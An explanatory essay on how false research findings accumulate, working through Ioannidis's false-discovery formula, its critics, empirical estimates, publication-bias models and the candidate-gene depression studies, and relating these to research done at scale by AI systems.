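# When research output outpaces checking: how false findings accumulate, and what this means for overseeing AI researchers

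## How to work out what share of findings is false

Some of the findings researchers publish, meaning claims they report as supported by evidence, are false. A few false findings do little harm while other researchers have time to repeat the studies. But when a field produces claims faster than anyone can test them, false ones stay in the literature and later work builds on them. This has happened in genetics and psychology. AI systems that run studies and write papers with little human direction could cause the same problem in many more fields.

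If a field reports a hundred statistically significant positive results, the number that are true could be 94, 64 or 31. It depends on how many of the ideas the field tests are true and how good its studies are at detecting the true ones, and a reader can't see either from the results themselves. The usual standard of significance tolerates a 5% error rate, but that doesn't mean 95 of the hundred results are true.

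### The quantities involved

A significance test starts by assuming that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of getting data at least as extreme as the researchers' data. Researchers choose a cut-off in advance, called the significance threshold or alpha, and count a result as positive if its p-value is at or below it. Alpha is therefore the probability of a positive result when there is no effect, and most fields set it at 0.05. Colquhoun (2014) explains in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* that alpha applies only to tests where there is no effect. Alpha alone is not enough to work out what share of positive results come from such tests.

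Power is the probability that a study detects a real effect. It increases with sample size and effect size. People who plan clinical trials commonly aim for 80%, but a lot of research has far less. Colquhoun quotes an estimate by Button and colleagues that median power in neuroscience is between 8% and 31%.

The prior odds, written R, are the number of true hypotheses a field tests divided by the number of false ones. A field that tests 100 true hypotheses and 900 false ones has an R of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. Nobody observes R directly. It depends on how much there is to find and on how well researchers guess where to look.

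The false discovery rate is the share of reported positive findings that are false. Colquhoun illustrates it with a medical screening test for mild cognitive impairment, which correctly identifies 80% of people who have the condition and 95% of people who don't. Because only about 1% of the population has the condition, 86% of the people who test positive don't have it.

### Ioannidis's formula

In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis applied this reasoning to research as a whole. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave the share of positive findings that are true as

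**power × R / (power × R + alpha)**

The formula divides true positives by all positives, counted per false hypothesis tested. For each false hypothesis, the field also tests R true ones, which produce power × R true positives on average. The false hypothesis adds an average of alpha false positives. A finding is therefore more likely true than false when power × R exceeds alpha. At a power of 0.8 and an alpha of 0.05, this requires more than one true hypothesis for every sixteen false ones.

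If a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, studies with a power of 0.8 will detect 80 of the 100 real effects. Of the 900 false hypotheses, 5% (45) will come out positive by chance. The field then reports 125 positive findings, of which 36% are false. If power drops to 0.2, the studies detect only 20 real effects. There are still 45 false positives, but they now make up 69% of the 65 positive findings. So the share of findings that are false can rise sharply without researchers making any more false claims. Low power also inflates the effect sizes reported in true findings, because a weak study reaches significance mainly when chance has exaggerated the effect. In Colquhoun's simulations with a power of about 0.2, significant results overstated the true effect nearly twofold.

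Prior odds matter at least as much. If half of the hypotheses are true, a power of 0.8 gives a false discovery rate of only 6%. As an example with much lower odds, Ioannidis imagined a scan of 100,000 gene variants for links to schizophrenia, with ten real links among them and a power of 0.6. At an alpha of 0.05, the scan would find six real links and about 5,000 false ones.

Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones, does not by itself change these percentages. In the first version of the example, all 125 positive findings are published with or without it. But readers don't see the 875 negative results, which are the best clue to how many hypotheses the field had to test.

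Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether its finding holds. *Inference after selection with the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini, 2020) distinguishes this from reproducing a study, which means running the original data through the analysis again. Replication is a strong filter if the repeat studies have decent power. If researchers repeat all 125 studies at a power of 0.8, about 64 of the 80 true findings succeed along with two of the 45 false ones, so only 3% of the twice-confirmed findings are false. Sixteen true findings also fail, which is why one failed replication settles little. In the low-power field, if the repeat studies are as weak as the originals, roughly a third of the twice-confirmed findings are still false.

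### Adding bias

So far every study has been honest and competent. Ioannidis added a term, u, for the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway. They might drop inconvenient patients, try subgroups until one works, or change the outcome they measure. The formula becomes

**R × (power + u × (1 − power)) / [R × (power + u × (1 − power)) + alpha + u × (1 − alpha)]**

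In the worked example with a power of 0.8, honest analysis leaves 855 negative results from false hypotheses and 20 from true ones. If u is 0.1, a tenth of each group are reported as findings anyway. This adds about 86 false positives and two true positives, which raises the false discovery rate from 36% to 61%.

| Power | Bias (u) | True positives | False positives | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
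| 0.8 | 0 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 82 | 131 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 86 | 302 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 45 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 28 | 131 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 44 | 302 | 87% |

Ioannidis then put in values he thought might be typical of different kinds of research. Findings from a well-run randomized trial, with even prior odds and a u of 0.1, are true about 85% of the time. For a well-powered exploratory study in epidemiology, with prior odds of 1 to 10 and a u of 0.3, the figure is 20%. For searches through thousands of candidate genes, it is about 0.1%. Because well-run randomized trials are a small part of the literature, he concluded that most published findings are false, and wrote that this "can be proven".

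### The objection that no study could ever convince

In *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature*, the methodologists Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected to the word "proven". They agreed that false findings are more common than many readers suspect, but argued that Ioannidis had set up the calculation so that evidence could hardly affect the result.

Their argument is easiest to follow in odds. The odds that a hypothesis is true after a study equal the odds before it multiplied by the Bayes factor, which measures how much better the hypothesis predicts the data than "no effect" does. In Ioannidis's formula without bias, the Bayes factor of a positive result is power divided by alpha. With an alpha of 0.05, that is 16 for a power of 0.8, and only 20 even for a perfect power of 1. Bias lowers the 16 to 5.7 when u is 0.1 and to 2.6 when u is 0.3. Statisticians commonly read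 a factor of 3 to 5 as weak evidence and one above 20 as strong. A stricter threshold barely helps once bias is in the formula. With a power of 0.95 and a u of 0.3, the factor never exceeds 3.2, however small alpha is.

Part of this ceiling comes from treating every p-value below 0.05 alike. Goodman and Greenland calculate that a p-value of exactly 0.001 multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 99, enough to raise its probability from 1% to 50%. A p-value of exactly 0.05 multiplies the odds by only 2.7. Treating the two alike understates the evidence from strong results, though it also overstates the evidence from marginal ones. When Colquhoun simulated a field where one hypothesis in ten is true and kept only the results with p-values between 0.045 and 0.05, 76% of them were false.

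The rest of the ceiling comes from u, which Goodman and Greenland criticized for combining very different kinds of conduct in one number. A trial of a heart drug might show no clear effect on deaths (p = 0.20) but a marked one on heart function (p = 0.001). The investigators might emphasize heart function, leave the deaths out of the report, or doctor the data until the drug seems to save lives. Only doctoring the data creates the kind of false finding that u describes. In the other two cases, the claim about heart function could be sound even if the report misleads about the drug overall. Goodman and Greenland also thought that Ioannidis had penalized exploratory research twice, with a low R and again with a high u. In a companion letter, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis* (2007), they pointed to "a degree of circularity", because the only designs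 that ended up with a better than even chance of being right were those Ioannidis had given at least an even chance at the start.

Replying under the same main title, Ioannidis (2007) denied having claimed that no study can convince, and pointed to the spread in his own results, from 0.1% to 85%. The formula accepts any alpha, he wrote, and 0.05 is the threshold that many fields really use; almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. He also thought that most research other than large trials would stay below 50% true with no bias at all. (They disagreed as well about what happens when many teams test the same question, a separate problem.)

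The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Ioannidis himself called the methods and results "practically identical", and his reply gives the ceiling in another form. As chance errors approach zero, the share of true findings approaches R / (R + u). In the worked example, where R is 0.11, a u of 0.1 would mean that only 53% of findings were true even with no chance errors. Goodman and Greenland seem right that this is not proof, because the conclusion depends heavily on u and Ioannidis gave illustrative values rather than measured ones. But even without bias, fewer than 30% of positive findings are true in exploratory research with prior odds of 1 to 10 and a power of 0.2.

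### Estimates from published p-values

Jager and Leek (2013), in *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate*, tried to measure the share of false findings from published p-values instead of calculating it from assumed inputs. They wrote a program that searched the abstracts of all 77,430 papers published by five leading medical and epidemiological journals between 2000 and 2010, and collected 5,322 p-values. When there is no effect, every p-value is equally likely, so those below 0.05 are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, whereas a real effect makes p-values cluster near zero. Jager and Leek fitted a mixture of these two distributions to the significant results and estimated that 14% belonged to the even one, meaning they were false positives. Estimates for single journals ranged from 11% to 19%.

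They found no significant rise over the decade, or as submissions to the journals grew. This is limited reassurance, because their best estimate was an increase of half a percentage point a year, and they could not rule that out. Over ten years, it would add about five points to a rate of 14%.

Critics objected mainly to the data the method used. *Summary and discussion of "Why Most Published Research Findings Are False"* (Card and Srivastava, 2014) summarizes their main complaints. In a sample that Benjamini and Hechtlinger checked, a typical paper contained about 24 p-values but put only two in its abstract, and in 76% of papers the smallest p-value was one of those in the abstract. Picking the smallest of many p-values makes a null result look like a real effect. Jager and Leek's own simulations showed that when every researcher ran 20 tests and reported only the lowest p-value, the method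 underestimated the false discovery rate. It also drastically underestimated the rate when Schuemie and colleagues tried it on drug-safety style comparisons already known to have no effect.

The sample was also unusual. More than half of the papers with usable p-values were randomized trials or systematic reviews, which make up less than 5% of published papers and are the least likely to be wrong. Ioannidis called the work "flawed in sampling, calculations and conclusions", according to Science News' *To make science better, watch out for statistical flaws*. Benjamini and Hechtlinger showed that including results reported as "less than or equal to 0.05" raised the estimate to 20%, and they considered 30% or more realistic. Goodman thought the true figure lay between Jager and Leek's and Ioannidis's. In *Is most science false?* (2013), written after the exchange, Leek still thought it "pretty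 unlikely" that most published research is false, though he granted that the answer varies with the field, the journal and the meaning of "false".

In *Let's stop talking about published research findings being true or false* (2017), the statistician Andrew Gelman doubts that findings can be sorted into true and false at all, because a statistical claim is often only loosely tied to the scientific hypothesis behind it. Jager and Leek's method also needs a sharp line between no effect and some effect, but a weak study of a tiny effect produces p-values much like those from a study of no effect.

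Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, avoided this problem by estimating the maximum share of positive results that could be false. The share is largest if studies of real effects always succeed, because every negative result then comes from a false hypothesis. At an alpha of 0.05, false hypotheses produce 5 positives for every 95 negatives. If 30 studies in 100 come out positive, the 70 negatives imply about 3.7 false positives, or 12% of the 30. With lower power, some negatives would come from real effects, and the false share would be smaller.

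To apply this, Schimmack and Bartoš had to estimate what share of studies would have come out positive before journals and authors selected which results to report. They used only clinical trials, and one p-value per abstract, which addressed several of the earlier criticisms. Their maximum for the share of false findings was 13%, with an uncertainty range of 8% to 21%, and it fell below 5% at an alpha of 0.01. Selection was still heavy, since they estimated that about 30% of the results should have been significant, but 69.7% of those in the abstracts were. Their maximum assumes that false hypotheses come out positive only 5% of the time, so the kind of bias that u represents could push the true rate above it.

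For good clinical trials, the measured figures roughly agree with Ioannidis's prediction that 15% of findings are false. They are weak evidence about fields where the hypotheses tested are less likely to be true or the methods are looser. Even within medicine, *High-throughput analysis suggests differences in journal false discovery rate by subject area*, which covered 36,565 abstracts from 108 journals, found that rates differed with subject and with how often other papers cite a journal. Goodman and Greenland had argued in 2007 that a single rate for all of medicine could not be estimated, and that it is better to consider one field, disease or mechanism at a time.

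## When more output raises the share of false findings, and when it does not

The false discovery rate depends on prior odds, power, alpha and bias, not on how many studies a field runs. If a field doubles its output and changes nothing else, it produces twice as many false findings and twice as many true ones, so the false share stays the same. But researchers then have twice as many mistakes to find and correct, so it helps to distinguish the false share of new findings from the number of false findings that nobody has corrected yet. Researchers usually want several supporting studies before they treat a claim as settled, so the false share of a field's accepted facts can be far lower than that of its new findings, though it doesn't have to be.

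### More findings, the same number of checks

Suppose a field reports 1,000 findings a year, of which 400 are false, and can check 100 of them, chosen at random. If the checks are always right, they remove 40 false findings, leaving 360 among 960, or 37.5%. If output rises to 5,000 findings a year, still 40% false, 100 checks again remove 40, leaving 1,960 false findings among 4,960, or 39.5%. The number of uncorrected false findings has grown more than fivefold, but the chance that a randomly chosen finding is false has risen by only two percentage points.

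The false share changes so little because checks covered only 10% of findings to begin with, and now cover 2%. It would change more in a field that checks most of its work. With 900 checks a year, the false share of the findings that remain after checking would be about 6% at the lower output and 35% at the higher one. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) states the general rule in terms of manuscripts, which is that k times as many of them leave roughly 1/k as much checking for each, unless reviewing capacity also grows.

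The stock of uncorrected false findings equals the number that arrive each year multiplied by the average time before someone corrects them. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, take this from Little's law, a standard result about queues. If 400 false findings arrive each year and last ten years on average, the stock settles at 4,000. If 2,000 arrive each year, it settles at 20,000, but only if the field makes five times as many corrections, to keep the average at ten years. If it can't, the wait gets longer and the stock keeps growing. In the example with 100 checks, 400 false findings arrive each year and 40 leave, so the stock rises by 360 a year without limit. Kamitani and Shirakawa expect AI to speed up arrivals much more than corrections, which depend on new data, independent teams and human scrutiny.

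Peer review, a much weaker check than replication, is already under strain. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and that Springer Nature's rose by more than 30%. Through much of the twentieth century, the number of scientific publications grew by 4% to 6% a year. Editors using one large submission system more than doubled their invitations to reviewers over eight years, but the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. On these figures, the number of accepted invitations can't have grown much unless the number sent far more than doubled.

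Achim also built a mathematical model in which checking capacity can shrink. Editors in the model can't see how good a researcher is, so they judge partly by the scope of a submission, since weaker researchers find ambitious work hard to produce. When production gets easier, weaker researchers can imitate ambitious work, and reviewers spend more of their time on weak papers. Reviewers volunteer in the hope of establishing something worthwhile, so they then offer less time. Past a certain point, verified knowledge stops rising and may fall, even if editors assign reviews as well as possible. If editors could observe quality directly, easier production would never reduce verified knowledge. Achim doesn't estimate how close any real field is to the turning point.

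### What makes the new findings worse

The share of false findings rises if the extra findings are less reliable than the original ones. If 80% of the additional 4,000 are false instead of 40%, then 3,600 of the 5,000 findings are false, or 72%.

Weaker hypotheses are enough to cause this. At a power of 0.8 and an alpha of 0.05, 40% of a field's findings are false when about one hypothesis in twelve is true, and 80% are false when one in 65 is. Researchers who can run only a few studies a year have good reason to start with their most promising ideas. As studies get cheaper, they can work further down the list. The 4,000 extra findings include 800 true ones, so the field now reports 1,400 true findings a year instead of 600. But a given finding is less likely to be true, and picking out the true ones takes checks that the field may not be able to do.

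Selective reporting can also raise the share of false findings, even when the hypotheses are as good as before. If there is no effect, the chance that at least one of m independent analyses comes out positive is 1 − (1 − alpha)^m. With an alpha of 0.05, that chance passes 50% at 14 analyses. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, and a power of 0.8, a single analysis of each hypothesis gave a false discovery rate of 36%. If researchers instead try five independent analyses of each hypothesis and report any positive result, they will find practically all of the 100 real effects along with 204 false ones, so 67% of their findings will be false. With twenty analyses, 85% will be. Real analyses of the same data overlap, so twenty of them would produce fewer false findings than twenty independent ones. When an analysis takes a person several days, the time required limits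 how many anyone will try, and Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that generative AI removes this limit.

Careless methods can also spread without anyone deciding to cut corners. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories competing to publish. In the version that matters most here, every laboratory has a power of 0.8 and one new hypothesis in ten is true. Laboratories differ in effort, on a scale from 1 to 100. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work:

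- At an effort of 75, where all the laboratories start, the false positive rate is 5% and a laboratory begins a study in about 63% of time steps.
- At an effort of 1, the false positive rate is 67% and a laboratory begins a study in every step.

Journals in the simulation publish only positive new results. The careless laboratory therefore publishes nearly nine times as many new findings as the careful one, and 88% of its new findings are false, compared with 36% of the careful laboratory's. After each time step, an old laboratory closes, and a laboratory with a strong publication record founds a new one that copies its methods with small random changes. Over many generations, effort falls to its minimum.

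Smaldino and McElreath then tried to stop the decline with replication. They made every replication publishable and set the penalty for a finding that failed to replicate at 100 times the reward for publishing it. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. Some careless laboratories avoided being caught by luck, and these had the best records of all, so new laboratories copied their methods. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, adapted the simulation and found that only 0.2% of runs avoided the decline when nobody audited the laboratories.

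*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports a mistake in the simulation. Kohrt rebuilt the simulation from the written description without looking at the original code, and one result didn't match. In the original program, laboratories could evolve a greater tendency to replicate, but this did not change what they did. With the error fixed, laboratories first switch almost entirely to replications, which they do carelessly because journals in the simulation accept them all. They later return to new research, also done carelessly. The main conclusion still held. Kohrt and colleagues doubted that an ordinary review of the code would have caught the error.

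The evidence that this has happened in real science is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 0.24, with no sign of improvement despite decades of appeals for larger studies. That fits a system in which careful work isn't rewarded, but it shows standards staying low, not collapsing as they do in the simulation. Smaldino and McElreath also acknowledge that many hiring committees try to judge the quality of a researcher's work, which their simulation leaves out.

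### Many teams on one question

More output can also mean more teams testing the same idea. Ioannidis worked out what happens when n teams each run one study of every hypothesis and a claim counts as a finding if at least one of them gets a positive result. Without bias, the share of such claims that are true is

**R × (1 − (1 − power)^n) / [R × (1 − (1 − power)^n) + 1 − (1 − alpha)^n]**

With an R of 0.1, a power of 0.5 and an alpha of 0.05, 50% of positive findings are true when one team tests each hypothesis. Suppose instead that ten teams test each of 10 true hypotheses and 100 false ones. All ten true hypotheses will almost certainly get at least one positive result, but so will about 40 of the false ones, because each is tested ten times with a 5% chance of a false positive each time. Only about 20% of the hypotheses with a positive result are then true.

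Adding teams does not make the individual studies less reliable. With ten teams, a true hypothesis gets five positive results on average and a false one gets 0.5. Since there are ten times as many false hypotheses as true ones, half of all positive studies still concern true hypotheses, as they did with one team. The harm comes from treating a claim with one positive study out of ten as if it had been tested only once. Ioannidis concluded that findings are less likely to be true in "hotter" fields, where many teams race to announce positive results and pay attention to isolated discoveries.

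Someone who counts the positive studies can do much better. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) extended the formula to claims with several positive results. If R is 0.1 and ten studies test a claim, a claim with at least three positive results is 90% likely to be true when power is 0.8, and 74% likely even when power is 0.2. The table applies their method to the example with a power of 0.5.

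| Teams testing each hypothesis | True share with at least one positive | True share with at least three positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | not possible |
| 5 | 30% | 98% |
| 10 | 20% | 89% |
| 50 | 10% | 18% |

Three positive studies are strong evidence when ten teams have tried but weak evidence when fifty have, because a false hypothesis has a 46% chance of getting three or more positives from fifty teams. So a reader needs to know how many teams tried. More positive studies are needed when the prior odds are low. With one true hypothesis for every 10,000 false ones and power of 0.2, a claim needs eight positive studies out of ten before it is at least 70% likely to be true. Moonesinghe and colleagues assumed no bias and no hidden results, and warned that replication improves reliability only if researchers report all their studies.

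Pfeiffer and Hoffmann (2009), in *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research*, looked for the effect of popularity in research on yeast. They used software to search the titles and abstracts of papers for statements that two yeast proteins interact, and found more than 60,000, covering some 30,000 different interactions. They compared these statements with the results of automated experiments that test nearly all pairs of proteins at once. Those experiments produce many errors, but the errors don't depend on how popular a protein is.

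As the formula would suggest, the effect was much larger for claims than for individual statements. When Pfeiffer and Hoffmann counted each interaction once, however many papers reported it, a tenfold rise in the combined popularity of the two proteins was associated with 37% lower odds that an automated experiment confirmed the interaction. When they counted every statement separately, the odds were only about 5% lower, or 17% lower in a smaller set that experts had compiled by hand. They suggest the smaller effect could come from researchers in competitive areas pushing harder for positive results. Overall, interactions of popular proteins were about half as likely to be confirmed. Some of this difference may not be due to false findings, because a well-studied protein may have many real but minor interactions that occur only in special conditions and that the automated experiments miss.

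### How a false claim becomes accepted fact

Counting positive studies works only if readers also hear about the negative ones. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled what happens when they don't. The model follows one claim, which is either true or false, through a series of studies:

1. Researchers test the claim. If it is false, the result is positive with probability alpha. If it is true, the result is positive with a probability equal to the power.
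2. Journals publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones.
3. Readers update their belief after each published study, using the correct alpha and power but assuming that journals publish everything.
4. This continues until readers are sure enough to accept the claim as fact or reject it. Under the strict standard in the model, they must be 99.9% sure.

With an alpha of 0.05 and power of 0.6, each published positive multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12, and each published negative multiplies them by 0.42. Starting from even odds, a claim needs three positives in a row to be accepted, but eight negatives in a row to be rejected.

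Suppose researchers test a false claim 200 times and get about 10 positive results and 190 negative ones. If journals publish all the positives and a tenth of the negatives, readers see 10 positives and 19 negatives, which multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 4,500. If journals publish a fifth of the negatives, readers see 38 of them, and the published results divide the odds by about 3,000. The published results start to lower the odds once journals publish more than about 15% of the negatives, though chance results in the early studies can shift the odds either way. Nissen and colleagues conclude that, with these error rates, readers will probably accept a false claim unless journals publish negative results at least 20% as often as positive ones.

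There is evidence that actual rates have been lower. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive. Only 3 of the 24 negative trials were published as negative, and another 5 were published with their results recast as positive.

In this model, if published studies push belief toward a false claim on average, more studies only get the claim accepted sooner. Stricter standards of evidence may not help, because the extra evidence comes from the same biased selection of studies. With an alpha of 0.25, a power of 0.8 and fewer than about 30% of negative results published, a stricter standard makes readers more likely to accept a false claim. If selective reporting raises the real false positive rate to 25% while readers assume it is 5%, they can end up accepting false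 claims even when journals publish every negative result.

Nearly all true claims gain acceptance in the model. False claims are accepted less often if journals become more willing to publish negative results as a claim gains support, which seems plausible because a result that contradicts a popular belief is newsworthy. Nissen and colleagues note that the model leaves out other safeguards, such as the possibility that researchers lose interest in a claim before settling it or that a false fact starts to conflict with other facts. They say the model is meant for modest claims that rest on one or two dozen studies, not for conclusions with massive support, such as that smoking causes cancer.

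*Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015) models a whole population of claims instead of a single one. In the model, researchers either test a new hypothesis or repeat a published study, and each claim has a tally equal to its published positive results minus its published negative ones. Replication gradually raises the tallies of true claims and lowers those of false ones. The tally at which a claim is probably true depends mostly on the share of hypotheses that are true and on the false-positive rate (alpha). If one hypothesis in ten is true, power is 0.8 and alpha is 0.05, a tally of two is enough. If one in a thousand is true, power is 0.6, alpha is 0.1 and many negative results go unpublished, the tally must be at least five.

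The amount of replication had little effect on how reliable claims were at a given tally. It mainly changed how many claims reached that tally. This suggests that a field whose output outgrows its checking could keep its accepted facts fairly reliable by accepting nothing without several replications. But it would also accumulate unresolved claims, some of them true.

The two models lead to different conclusions about unpublished negative results. McElreath and Smaldino found that leaving out negative results on new hypotheses often does no harm and can help, because most new hypotheses are false and publishing every failure draws replications towards claims that nobody needs to test again. Nissen and colleagues reply that this may depend on judging claims only by the number of positive results minus the number of negative ones. By that measure, three positives and four negatives count the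 same as a single negative. But with an alpha of 0.05 and a power of 0.6, the seven studies multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 54, while the single negative cuts them by more than half. Nissen and colleagues seem right about how to weigh evidence that readers already have, but McElreath and Smaldino have a point that reading and following up every failure takes time. In both models, publishing failed replications helps to weed out false claims.

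Several positive studies are also weaker evidence if the same people produced them. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) tested this in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, using 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular human gene. They compared these claims with results from a large program of automated experiments. Guessing would get the direction right about half the time. Among the claims that the experiments could test reliably, those with little support, nearly all from a single paper, matched 19.0% more often than chance. Those with the strongest support, from about seven papers on average, matched 45.5% more often.

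This suggests that repeated study separates true claims from false ones, although 89% of the claims appeared in only one paper. Researchers may also have been following up on better ideas, which would explain some of the difference. For claims that later gained strong support, the first published study already had the direction right 72% of the time, compared with 60% for single-paper claims.

Danchev and colleagues then took 2,493 claims with support from several papers and measured how far a few authors dominated the work on each. The odds that a claim matched the automated results were 64% lower in the most centralised communities than in the least centralised. A claim with wide support from a centralised community was about as likely to hold up as a claim from a single paper. Papers with authors in common agreed with each other 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate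 teams. Danchev and colleagues think false claims can become accepted facts in the way Nissen and colleagues describe, but mainly in centralised communities. Their data can't prove that centralisation is the cause, since tightly connected groups may also choose different questions.

Research by AI systems could be less independent than even the most centralised of these communities, because many systems may use the same underlying model and read the same literature. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes how one AI system might cite another's claim as prior evidence, and the repeated claim would then look like confirmation. In the mathematical model of *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), once AI-written papers exceed a certain share of a literature, their shared errors determine its majority view. Kamitani and Shirakawa calculate that n results, with a correlation of c between any two, carry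 as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × c) independent results. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred results carry as much information as about nine independent ones, and a thousand as much as about ten.

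## Candidate-gene studies of depression

For about twenty-five years, researchers looked for the genetic causes of depression by testing one promising gene at a time. The review *Major Depressive Disorder* counts more than 1,500 of these studies, covering over 200 genes. When much larger samples became available, researchers tested the 18 most popular genes again and found almost no evidence linking them to depression. By then, the best-known claim, about a gene involved in transporting serotonin, had lasted almost sixteen years and prompted more than a hundred follow-up papers.

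### Why researchers chose these genes

Twin studies suggest that genes account for about 37% of the differences between people in their risk of depression, so researchers had reason to look for the variants involved. But in the 1990s, measuring variants across the whole genome cost too much, and they had to pick a few. A candidate-gene study tests one variant that theory suggests should affect the trait.

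Serotonin was an obvious place to start, because common antidepressants act on it. Nerve cells release serotonin into the gap between them, and a protein called the serotonin transporter carries it back into the cell. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) block this protein. 5-HTTLPR is a variant in the stretch of DNA that controls how much of the transporter a cell makes. It has a long version and a short version. The short version lacks 44 of the DNA letters in the long one and leads to less of the transporter. Everyone inherits two copies, which can be two short, two long or one of each. The variant was also common and easy to measure with the methods of the time.

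Early studies reported a link between the short version and depression, but attempts to replicate this gave inconsistent results. The original findings might have been false. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) describes two other explanations, which kept the research going by suggesting several new hypotheses. The variant might matter only in certain environments, or researchers might have the right gene but the wrong variant within it.

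*A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn et al., 2002) had already given reason to be careful. It found more than 600 reported links between common gene variants and diseases of all kinds. Researchers had studied 166 of these links at least three times, and only six had replicated consistently. Some of the other 160 may still have been true, since two repeat studies with a power of 0.5 would both detect a true link only a quarter of the time. But well over half of the 160 had been replicated at least once, so anyone who wanted a second study to support a doubtful link could usually find one.

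### The 2003 study of stress and depression

*Influence of Life Stress on Depression* (Caspi et al., 2003) proposed that the short version of 5-HTTLPR makes people more vulnerable to stress rather than causing depression by itself, which is called a gene-by-environment interaction. Other work gave the idea some support. Mice with a disrupted transporter gene reacted more fearfully to stress. Monkeys with the short version had lower serotonin activity if they grew up in stressful conditions, but not otherwise. In brain scans, people with the short version responded more strongly to frightening stimuli.

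Caspi and colleagues studied 847 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, whom researchers had followed since childhood. They counted stressful events between the ages of 21 and 26, such as losing a job or a home, and assessed depression at 26. The variant made no difference on its own. But among people with four or more stressful events, 33% of those with at least one short copy had become depressed, compared with 17% of those with two long copies.

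Given the group sizes in the paper, that compares about 30 of 91 people with 5 of 29. Two more cases among the 29 would have raised the 17% to 24%. The statistical tests used the whole sample, not just these 120 people, but the results were still weak. Caspi and colleagues looked for the interaction in self-reported symptoms, diagnoses, suicidal thoughts or attempts, and reports from people who knew the participants. They repeated the analysis with childhood maltreatment as the source of stress. Most of the p-values were between 0.02 and 0.06. As Goodman and Greenland showed, p-values this close to 0.05 are weak evidence. Several such results would be stronger evidence together if they were independent, but these all came from the same people.

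The study had strengths. Caspi and colleagues checked whether stress between ages 21 and 26 also "predicted" depression at 18 or 21. It didn't, as one would expect if stress was the cause. They also wrote that it was premature to speculate about clinical uses until others had replicated the findings. By July 2018, other papers had cited the study more than 8,000 times.

### What the follow-up studies looked like

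Duncan and Keller (2011), in *A Critical Review of the First 10 Years of Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction*, collected all 103 candidate gene-by-environment studies that they could find from 2000 to 2009, covering many genes and several psychiatric conditions. Of the 47 studies that tested a new interaction, 45 (96%) were positive, compared with 10 of the 37 replication attempts (27%). Because some interactions had more than one replication attempt, Duncan and Keller also counted only the first attempt for each, and two of nine were positive.

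The gap suggests that researchers published new ideas mainly when they worked. The replication attempts seem to have gone through a similar filter:

- The 10 positive replications had a median sample of 154 people, and the 27 negative ones had a median of 377.
- Of the negative replications, 17 appeared in papers that also reported a new positive finding. The other 10 had a median sample of 1,019.

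Larger studies should find a real effect more often than small ones, but here they found it less often. That makes sense if authors and journals published small studies only when the results were positive. Such selective publication also helps explain why as many as 27% of replications succeeded. If nearly all the original claims were false and researchers had published every honest test, close to 5% should have succeeded.

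Most of these studies were also much too small. The median sample across all 103 was 345. Duncan and Keller simulated interactions of different sizes and found that a study with 345 people had less than 10% power to detect an interaction that explained 0.1% of the differences between people. They called an effect of that size moderate by the standards of genetics. Detecting an effect ten times as large with 80% power would still have required about 600 people.

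To estimate the false discovery rate, Duncan and Keller also needed to know what share of tested hypotheses were true. An earlier review had estimated that 95% of reported direct links between candidate genes and disease were false. From this, they calculated that 0.3% to 3% of the hypotheses tested about direct links had been true, depending on statistical power. The share could be lower for gene-environment interactions, because a researcher has to guess both the gene and the environment correctly.

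If 1% of hypotheses are true and power is 10%, studies of 1,000 hypotheses will detect one of the 10 true ones. Tests of the 990 false hypotheses will produce about 50 positive results, so 98% of the positive findings will be false. On more generous assumptions, with 5% of hypotheses true and power of 55%, 63% will be false. Duncan and Keller said that the actual share of false findings could be higher, lower or in between.

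In the 98% case, only about 5% of tests would come out positive, so 45 positive findings would imply roughly 900 tests. The literature contained just 47, so most would have gone unreported. The missing tests could include extra analyses of the same data, not just whole abandoned studies. A researcher with one dataset can change the measure of depression, the type of stress or the subgroup, or can compare people with two short copies to everyone else instead of counting copies. Duncan and Keller saw each of these variations at least once among studies that claimed to support the 5-HTTLPR result.

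### Why combining the studies did not settle the question

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, produced conflicting results on the interaction between 5-HTTLPR and stress. Two from 2009, by Munafò and colleagues and by Risch and colleagues, found no interaction. Two larger ones, by Karg and colleagues in 2011 and Sharpley and colleagues in 2014, found strong evidence for it.

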